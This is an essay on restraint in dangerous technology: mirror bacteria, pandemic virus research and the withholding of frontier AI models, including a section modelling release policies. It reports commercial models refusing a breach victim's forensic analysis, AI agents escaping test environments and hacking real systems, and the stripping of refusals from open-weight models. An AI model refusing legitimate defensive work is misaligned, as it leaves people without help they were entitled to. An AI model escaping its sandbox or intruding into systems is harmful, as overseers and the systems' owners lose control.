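This is close to what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, and Joy would presumably have approved of it too. The monitoring might give governments a choke point, because ordinary organisms do not make mirror DNA and anyone attempting a mirror cell would have to buy its ingredients or make them chemically. One proposal would extend the screening that some firms already apply to orders for ordinary DNA, letting companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but nothing resembling a whole genome.

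Scientists disagree most about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror-image version could make mirror drugs more cheaply. It couldn't multiply or infect anyone, but it would remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Smith says nobody knows how many difficult steps would then remain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told BBC Science Focus that he would prefer scientists not to make a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell.

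Smith thinks research should stop well short of a finished organism, and points to the editing of human embryos. Scientists had developed the technique and relied on a norm against using it to produce children. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done so. Because the norm had allowed scientists to develop everything short of that last step, a single person could break it.

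Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, favour a more flexible approach in which researchers stop and deliberate before developing certain precursor technologies. Two of these five writers had signed the 2024 warning. The RAND scientist replies that this procedure suits legitimate researchers but does not take enough account of people who want to cause harm. The procedure would be a poor safeguard if researchers deliberated, went ahead and published, because a terrorist could then use the result. The RAND scientist therefore wants a wide "firebreak", even if it rules out some harmless work.

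### Whether the danger is real and the cost small

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the warning overstates the risk. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and he believes chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be much less dangerous than drug-resistant germs.

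The anthrax bacterium provides some support for this. Its coat is made of a mirror-image amino acid, and an experimental vaccine based on that coat produced antibodies in mice. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless. But they think the immune system probably could not cut up mirror proteins, which it must do to mount its fuller response, and they would not want to rely on the remaining defences. They also raise the possibility, for which they have no evidence, that mirror microbes already live unnoticed somewhere on Earth, in which case other life may be able to cope with them.

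Antibiotics might save a patient but could not protect a forest, and Smith adds that people might need to take them continuously if mirror bacteria lived in soil and dust. Perrin may still be right about how virulent the bacteria would be, but the most direct way to find out would be to make them, which the authors want to prevent. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by testing mirror molecules on immune cells and existing antibiotics on their targets, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for such work.

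The harm from stopping the research depends on how useful mirror cells would be. Ordinary cells cannot make mirror proteins, and chemical methods are hard to scale up, so some scientists have suggested growing mirror bacteria to make drugs. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the debate for focusing mostly on the dangers. Adamala and colleagues answer that drug makers can produce the molecules by other means. Those means may be slower and more expensive, and a ban on the mirror ribosome would remove one of the more promising ones. Some patients might then wait longer for a useful drug.

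The earlier test left out losses of this kind, and once people count them, the size of the catastrophe does matter. It is reasonable to delay some drugs to avoid even a small chance of an irreversible disaster. The same reasoning could justify banning almost anything if people applied it to every speculative danger, so it needs a plausible mechanism and a narrow ban, as in the case against mirror bacteria.

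### Secret programmes and falling costs

A government could afford a project of this size and might hide it, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) suggest that someone might try to create a mirror organism because they reject the scientific warnings, believe they could control the risks, or think it would make a usable weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making one as a weapon, since it covers biological agents of any origin, but it has no inspectors and allows peaceful research.

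Kalra and colleagues, writing for RAND, recommend that the United States renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of working on it. This is sound advice, because an American mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from a Chinese or Russian one. They also want early cooperation with China and as little secrecy as possible. A classified American project on mirror life, even a defensive one, would invite suspicion, as Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons may have done in Moscow. A secret state programme would help terrorists only if something leaked from it, as anthrax probably did in 2001.

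Falling costs are a more serious problem for the argument about small groups. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of people who might attempt it. Much of that progress will come from work that the moratorium would permit. Chemists will get better at making long mirror molecules for drugs, and biologists will learn to assemble ordinary cells from scratch.

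Suppose, for illustration, that the cost starts at $500 million and halves every three years. After fifteen years it is about $16 million, which a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo might be able to raise. The group would still need to find the right people and keep them working together unnoticed. But by then a moratorium on only the last step would offer much less protection than it does today, which is why its supporters also want controls on the genome, the proteins and the ingredients.

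AI may bring the date forward. Smith said in 2025 that the usual estimate of ten to thirty years did not really allow for it, and that Church thought a mirror cell might be only a couple of years away. Smith expected AI to help less here than with other biological threats, because most of the remaining work is trial and error in the laboratory. That was a reasonable guess, but AI models have improved a lot since then, and robots may take over some of the laboratory work. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) still gave the range as ten to thirty years.

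### The dispute over pandemic-capable viruses

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who also signed the 2024 warning, had earlier made a similar argument about viruses. Some virologists collect unknown viruses from wild animals and test them in the laboratory to see which could start a pandemic. Esvelt objects mainly to the testing. Terrorists have no use for a virus in a bat if nobody knows that it is dangerous. If scientists identify it as a likely pandemic virus and publish its genome, as they usually do, anyone able to make viruses from synthetic DNA could make it. Esvelt thinks thousands of people have the necessary skills. He also notes that a natural pandemic begins in one place, while an attacker could start outbreaks in several.

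In 2021 the US Agency for International Development announced DEEP VZN, a five-year programme worth about $125 million to find and study unknown animal viruses in poorer countries. Esvelt and other biosecurity specialists argued against it, and the agency ended it in 2023.

Many virologists reply that they cannot prepare for viruses they do not understand. Surveillance teams need to know which viruses and mutations to look for, and vaccine designers need a head start. Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year partly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and learned which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. This is a strong argument for studying families of viruses but a weaker one for ranking unknown animal viruses by danger, since the most useful earlier work was on SARS and MERS, which had already infected people. Some virologists doubt that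 the ranking works at all. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in 2018 that the money would do more good if health workers used it to watch for new infections in people.

Imperiale and Casadevall, who served on the US government's biosecurity advisory board, devised questions for judging experiments that make viruses more dangerous and have since applied them to mirror biology. They ask whether the work addresses a significant threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed the benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise the danger. In their view, work on most mirror molecules meets these criteria, but work on mirror organisms does not. They are reassured that this debate began before any dangerous experiment, since the debate over altered viruses started only after two teams had made bird flu strains that could spread between mammals.

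Restraint has a greater downside with viruses than with mirror bacteria because dangerous viruses also come from nature. They will keep passing from animals to people whatever virologists decide, and a missed warning could lead to many deaths even if no terrorist ever tries to make a virus. Abstaining also achieves less, since the genomes of the 1918 influenza virus and smallpox are already public. Esvelt proposes investing in defences that don't depend on knowing the virus in advance, such as better masks, cleaner indoor air and routine sequencing of sewage. These would replace some of the benefits of identifying viruses, but not vaccines, which must be designed for a particular target. His case is therefore strongest against publishing a ranked list of untested animal viruses, where the benefit to vaccine makers is most doubtful and the benefit to an attacker is clearest.

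## AI models that their developers hold back

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so scientists can still decide whether one should exist. AI developers usually make their choice later, when they decide who may use a finished model. Most of this restraint comes from companies. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, give it to selected customers, or run it on its own computers and sell access while watching for misuse. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

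OpenAI held a model back as early as February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, but kept the largest version to itself because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published that version's weights 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study of when it makes sense to withhold a model. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had published a copy of about the same size.

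### What governments have added

Governments have mostly regulated the circumstances of these decisions rather than the decisions themselves. The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Few firms can make these chips, which makes them the closest thing AI has to a choke point. In January 2026 the government loosened some of these restrictions. It began reviewing sales to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The government also supports open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, because it wants American ones to be widely used.

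China requires companies that offer AI to the public to follow rules on content, privacy and security, but these rules do not cover research or internal use. It also encourages its developers to share their models abroad. As Commey points out, American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, and China's rules give the government no power over copies in other countries.

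In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that receives reports of software flaws found with the help of AI, checks them, and passes them to the people who run government systems and critical infrastructure. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside them much as employees do. He wants Congress to go further and let the government block a dangerous model.

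### What the companies withheld in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to several dozen organisations, including large technology firms and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair widely used software first. This creates a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a new capability before it becomes public. OpenAI has a similar scheme that lets security professionals who pass its checks use models with fewer restrictions.

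By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of all new frontier models. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

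The company separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay.

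Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to have little effect. Lifland reports that their modelling suggests it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever the researchers learn in that time. The forecasters expect more from a second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help develop the next. If the company kept to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later than it otherwise would.

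A delay of a few days would hardly affect a criminal group. Anthropic's use of the training delay may matter more. The company delayed training mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, which is roughly its tendency to do what its developers and users intend. A thief who copied the weights would have the model's full capability without any of the company's checks, much as the thieves of 2017 had the NSA's hacking tools. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal. Outsiders cannot yet measure how much harder theft has become. Nolan also reports that the company is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build models to safety and security work, after an earlier transfer of dozens.

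Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent at the market open after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much. Commercial motives can favour either withholding a model or releasing it. Commey notes that selling access to a hosted model protects a company's subscriptions and data whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a developer may withhold more than the public interest requires. But a developer may also publish weights to undercut a rival, leaving others to suffer the harm from misuse.

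In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### How soon other developers catch up

A company that withholds a model keeps a capability scarce only until someone else publishes an equivalent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the interval by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight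 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The interval has been short for some time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Raschka warns that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That caveat matters more now that Anthropic has paused general releases, because during the pause open-weight models can close in on what the public can buy even if the companies' internal models are pulling further ahead.

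In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That was before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, although neither completed the hardest network. That result is consistent with AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

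These estimates compare release dates, but not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). For its slightly smaller predecessor, Kimi K3, Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised AI chips. A lone attacker does not have that hardware, but he can rent it or pay a company that already runs the model. At launch, Moonshot's own service charged $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $10 per million of output (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that hosts the model can monitor its customers, but it is much harder to monitor someone who rents machines and loads the weights himself.

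A developer could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data to try to keep the model restricted even after its weights are published. The effect would probably be limited. Most of what a hacker needs is ordinary skill with software, which a company can't remove if it wants to sell a good programming assistant. An attacker with the weights could also train the model on the missing material, which is easy to find.

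### The attacks of autumn 2026

By the end of November 2026, Britain's cyber agency and private security companies were tracking a rise in AI-assisted hacks, according to CyberScoop. Attackers do not need a leading closed model, and some open-weight models are very cheap to run. Commey cites an AISI estimate from July that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimate uses advertised prices and leaves out the attacker's labour.

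A company that withholds its own model cannot stop attackers from using another developer's open one. Some attackers may also buy access to a closed model through a middleman, though its developer can make this harder by checking identities and closing accounts.

Security specialists called the period "Black October", after a rush of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, responded by asking whether he had underestimated the danger. His best guess in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) is that work to repair the internet has sped up and that strained emergency teams are a sign of the system working. This view has some merit, since defenders also find and announce flaws, and a flaw that a friendly researcher reports is one fewer for criminals to exploit. It is not possible to tell from the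 number of announcements whether they reflect a wave of attacks or a wave of repairs.

Cryptocurrency thefts are weak evidence either way. In late October, the exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars, but Lambert points out that the industry already had a very long history of hacks.

Fixing a flaw can help attackers. When the makers of an open-source program fix one, they often publish the changed code days before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the change can work out what was wrong. This used to take an expert considerable effort. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn such fixes for a popular web browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A programme that repairs thousands of flaws therefore also helps attackers find those flaws, and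 it makes people safer only if the updates arrive quickly.

### Whom withholding delays

To work out who loses time when a developer withholds a model, Commey divides the model's potential users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders are the many separate companies, hospitals and volunteer programmers who maintain software. Opportunists are attackers with few resources who will use a capability only if it is easy to get.

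Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a constant yearly rate, so a group that has not yet succeeded is as likely to succeed next month as it was last month. If the rate is *r*, the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e* to the power −*rt*. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunists have almost no way to find a substitute.

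If the developer publishes the model instead, everyone gets it at once, but only groups that would otherwise have lacked it benefit. If the model is equally useful to every group, and that usefulness counts as one unit, then the expected benefit of publication to a group after one year equals the chance that the group would otherwise still have lacked the model.

| Group | Substitutes found per year | Average wait | Units that release adds after one year |
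|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | almost none | very long | about 1.0 |

Withholding therefore delays small attackers most and well-resourced ones least, with ordinary defenders in between. The first two rows support the common objection to restraint, because the most capable attackers wait less than the people they attack. But people usually raise the objection about lone attackers and terrorists too, and those without money or connections fall in the last row, where the delay is longest.

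The gap between adversaries and defenders is also less certain than it appears in the table. Elsewhere in the study, Commey assumes that the model is worth 1.10 units to a sophisticated adversary and 0.95 to a defender. With those values, release adds slightly more for adversaries at six months but more for defenders from about seven months, and after a year it adds 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries. If defenders could find substitutes faster than adversaries, release would favour the adversaries at any date.

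A larger problem is that the calculation assumes the groups find their substitutes independently. In practice, one event often supplies all of them. When Moonshot publishes a model, a criminal gang, a hospital and a teenager can get it on the same day. If an equivalent open-weight model were certain to appear six months after a company withheld its own, the figures in the last column would all be zero at the one-year mark, because everyone would have the substitute and the company's decision would no longer matter. Commey lists such common shocks among the things the calculation leaves out.

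Withholding can still be useful in that case, because the leading companies keep producing better models. If they withhold each new model until rivals publish its equal, attackers without special access will always be about half a year behind the best models. Whether this protects anyone depends on what defenders do in that time.

### Whether a head start for defenders works

A defender-first window helps if the selected defenders get protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and *t* the length of the window in years. (This *s* is a rate, unlike the share *s* in the earlier test.) The chance that the defenders are first is

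*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. If defenders take six months on average (*m* = 2), adversaries find substitutes at an average rate of 0.95 a year, and the window lasts half a year, then the first factor is 0.68 and the second is 0.77, so the chance of success is about 52 per cent.

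| Defenders' rate *m* | Adversaries' rate *s* | Window *t* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 3 months | 35% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 6 months | 52% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 year | 64% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 6 months | 74% |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | 32% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

Doubling the length of the six-month window raises the chance from 52 to 64 per cent, but doubling the speed of the defenders raises it to 74. A longer window alone cannot raise the chance above 68 per cent. Developers have more control over the length of the window than over the defenders' speed, but money for testing, installing and maintaining repairs would often do more good. In the fifth row, adversaries need only three months on average, roughly the general lag of open-weight models. That lag is only a loose guide to *s*, since a criminal group may steal or buy access sooner, or take longer to put a published model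 to use.

Commey recommends tying the end of a window to results that outsiders can check, such as tested repairs and the number of important programs covered, rather than to a date. This seems right, because without such records nobody can tell a head start from a commercial privilege. No such records for Gold Eagle are public yet.

The formula describes one typical deployment and leaves out failed repairs, members of the selected group who leak the model, and the help that published fixes give attackers. In the formula, a defender is finished when protection is in place, which for software means when users have installed the update. WannaCry reached hospitals in 2017 because they had not installed an existing patch.

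### Four release policies compared

A head start is only one consideration, so Commey compares the total benefits and harms of four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first window, defenders get access before the model is released to the public. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards trained into the model or with very few.

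Public release has benefits unrelated to attacks, such as privacy for people who run the model themselves and less dependence on one supplier. It also lets many more defenders take part, including some who look after programs and languages that a small selected group would miss. The calculation sets these benefits against misuse by opportunists, harm that grows as adversaries get further ahead of defenders, and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights. It discounts harm in later years fairly steeply, by about 30 per cent a year.

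With the illustrative values, the defender-first window does slightly better than safeguarded weights, and controlled access is third. The best window lasts 1.72 years, which is close to the two-year limit that Commey imposed, so the figure is not a guide to policy. Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy did best in each.

| Policy | Score with the illustrative values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
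|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each policy is best under some conditions. Controlled access does best when misuse by opportunists is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It came first in 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and in 38.2 per cent in the highest quarter. Safeguarded weights gain most when additional defenders add a lot of protection. Weights with few restrictions are best only where misuse is so rare that safeguards would mainly hinder honest users.

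The shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. When Commey widened all the ranges, controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent, close to the 33.4 per cent for safeguarded weights. None of the inputs was measured. The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, and that safeguards on open weights stop 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse but that sophisticated adversaries can remove them.

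The last figure looks optimistic. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered copy, which an opportunist then only has to download. Such copies of earlier open models are easy to find. If safeguards stopped only a tenth of casual misuse, releasing weights with safeguards would be nearly the same as releasing them without, and the case for a window or for controlled access would be stronger.

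The calculation takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input, so it cannot settle an argument between someone who fears one and someone who does not. In the earlier test, the size of an attack cancelled out because it affected both sides equally. Here it does not, because developers can withdraw controlled access but cannot recall published weights. A person who thinks a future model could help someone kill millions will assign very great harm to irreversible release. The calculation will then favour controlled access whatever the substitution rates are, unless the same capability is about to become public anyway.

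### What outsiders lose

States lost very little protection when they gave up germ weapons, gas and mines. Holding back an AI model that finds software flaws takes away more protection, because defenders use it for much the same work as attackers do. Defenders outside the group given access must use weaker tools, so for them the third premise of the objection to restraint, that somebody loses a defence, is true.

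An incident at Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes open models, illustrates the loss. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into parts of the company's systems. Its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards did not distinguish a victim's evidence from an attacker's request. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

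Commey, who recounts the case, warns against reading too much into it. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and nobody measured how much time the defenders lost to the refusals. The case is still a clear example of restraint hindering a defender and another supplier making up for it. Two remedies would leave the ordinary safeguards in place. Organisations that expect to be attacked could keep a tested open-weight model ready on their own computers, or developers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked in advance, and keep a record of everything the responders do in it.

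The intruder was also a model that its developer had withheld. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own tests of hacking ability, which it had run with reduced safeguards, and named an internal research model as the main cause. Johnson reports that during the summer models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments, and that some of them hacked into real systems. Withholding a model from the public keeps criminals from using it unless someone steals it, but does not prevent harm the model may do while the company tests it.

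If an adversary already has an equivalent model, withholding one only weakens defenders. States that train their own models often do have an equivalent, so the case for release is strong when they are the adversary. Most terrorist groups are far from having one. They are closer to Commey's opportunists, and will have to wait for someone to publish the models they cannot steal or buy.

The answer may also depend on the kind of misuse. Thousands of programmers can use a model that finds software flaws to protect themselves, and they can issue a repair within days. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would protect the public much less. Vaccine developers might need it, but they are few enough for a company to check, and a hospital would not be safer for having it. Defences against pathogens also take longer to develop, and if they need two years on average (*m* = 0.5),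 a six-month window succeeds only about 18 per cent of the time at the same substitution rate of 0.95. A short head start therefore makes sense for software, but with pathogens a developer has better reason to keep the dangerous part of the capability under control for as long as no one else publishes it.

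## Who gains most when powerful technology gets cheaper

Withholding an AI model delays the spread of its capabilities, but matching the model gets cheaper every year. Writers on terrorism and technology disagree about who benefits most when prices fall. Some think small groups do, since governments could already afford the technology. Others think large organisations do, because they have the staff and money to make full use of it. Restraint protects people less each year if small groups gain most, but if large organisations do, a government or company that holds a capability back can still use its lead to prepare defences.

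### From dynamite to drones

In *Power to the People*, a history of the weapons that terrorists and insurgents adopted, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that small groups gain most. Hammes (2020) reviews the book and summarises its evidence in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. Cronin separates closed technologies, which governments develop and control, from open ones, which anyone can buy. Companies compete to make open technologies cheaper and easier to use, and attackers benefit along with everyone else.

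The oldest example is dynamite, which went on sale in the 1860s for mining and construction. Anarchists soon used it in hundreds of bombings around the world. Cronin examined 1,291 reported bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This suggests, but does not prove, that attacks followed the supply of explosives. The factories stood near mines, railways and industrial cities, where political violence was also likely, and a circle 300 miles across covers a large part of Europe.

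The Kalashnikov rifle, Cronin's second historical case, fits the theory less well. It gave insurgents as much firepower as many government troops had, but it spread mainly through governments, so it is better evidence that large military stocks are dangerous than that open markets are.

According to Cronin, small groups look for weapons that are cheap, simple, portable, effective, easy to get and easy to hide, and preferably useful in many settings. By this account, terrorists rarely use the newest technology and instead find unexpected uses for common items, as Islamic State did with camera drones. Beccaro (2023), in *Non-state actors and modern technology*, argues similarly from the group's drone operations that causing destruction no longer depends directly on organising large numbers of people.

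Governments had some success in limiting dynamite attacks. Hammes reports that regulation helped reduce bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while the United States, which did not regulate dynamite, had 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists between 1867 and 1934. Police cooperation probably also contributed to the reduction in Europe.

This history shows that small groups gained a lot from cheap explosives, but not that they gained more than states did. The Wall Street bomb of 1920 killed 30 people by Hammes's count, while armies had just used high explosives to kill millions.

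### Why a low price is not enough

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) that a group's ability to adopt a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how far the group has to reorganise. Horowitz tested this on suicide bombing, which is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits and trains people. If cost were all that mattered, nearly every terrorist group that wanted to use the tactic would have done so.

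Many militant groups never adopted suicide bombing or adopted it late. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did, the Palestine Liberation Organization took it up only after about two decades, and the Colombian FARC reportedly tried and failed. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the mid-1990s, but Osama bin Laden still sent commanders to learn what Horowitz calls tacit knowledge from Hezbollah before the bombing of two American embassies in 1998.

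Organisation in this sense is different from size. Among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were the most likely to adopt suicide bombing. The probability fell sharply as groups aged, because older groups had settled habits and specialists with a stake in the old methods. A small new group with the right contacts could therefore be better placed to adopt the tactic than a large old one. Horowitz also cites work by Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer, who found that larger groups carry out deadlier attacks. The evidence on adoption is limited because some groups may have been unwilling to use suicide bombers rather than unable to.

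Studies of drones suggest more clearly that large organisations gain most. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2016 that drone warfare needs industrial, organisational and technical support that few actors have. In 2022 they and three colleagues found that drones had not put weak forces on equal terms with strong ones in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Both studies are mainly about larger military drones, so they explain why the Houthis still need Iranian help but are a poor guide to the small shop-bought drones that Mexican cartels use.

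The most sophisticated cyberattacks have also been expensive. Rebecca Slayton estimated in 2017 that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. Criminal hackers need skilled staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a study of Conti, a gang that locked victims' files for ransom, which advertised jobs requiring considerable knowledge and training. Conti could presumably have attacked more people if it had filled those jobs. AI agents can now do part of that work, so the need for skilled staff protects the public less than it did when these scholars were writing.

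### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both sides of this argument can be right about AI. The performance of a model depends on how much its developer spends on computing and on how efficiently the developer can turn that money into performance. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more calculations, and training methods improve, so a model needs fewer of them. If *i* is the money invested, *h* converts money into calculations and *a* converts calculations into performance, then

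performance = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

As *h* and *a* improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Training a program to classify pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 anyone could afford to train that program, but a laboratory with $1,000 to spend could train a much better one.

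Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. Suppose that a company trains a model for $100 million and that a smaller developer has $1 million. The smaller developer needs a hundredfold improvement, which takes

ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

By then, the company's $100 million also buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. If AI chips also double their calculations per dollar every two years, as they did between 2006 and 2021, the smaller developer catches up with the original model sooner, in a little over two years.

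The largest developers are also increasing their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, roughly a fourfold increase each year. Much of that money pays for running models for customers, so it is only a loose guide to training budgets. The table shows what would happen if a training budget grew as fast. One unit is the computing that $1 million buys at the start, and better training methods count as extra computing.

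| Budget | Units at the start | Units after 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 100 |
| $100 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| $100 million, growing fourfold a year | 100 | about 350,000 |

The smaller developer reaches the company's old level in both cases. The ratio between them stays at 100 if the company's budget is fixed and rises to about 3,500 if the budget grows fourfold a year.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and that others will get it later. Before others get it, the leaders can test the capability and use it to build defences. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls a similar interval an "adaptation buffer".

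The value of the leader's advantage depends on the task. Some tasks have a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing. An attacker may also need only a certain level of capability from a model. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, that person can still use it when another company has a model 3,500 times larger in these terms. The larger model protects the public only if somebody can use it to make a better defence.

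### Training costs and running costs

The calculation above is for a group that trains its own model, which hardly any terrorist group would attempt. Training takes skilled engineers and good data as well as money. If somebody else publishes a model's weights or sells access to it, a group can skip the training and pay only to run the model. Publication of the weights has usually taken months rather than years.

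Running costs are falling faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in 1.8 years. In Epoch's steeper example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

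Such estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on a harder set. Another study estimated that prices fell tenfold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the level of performance.

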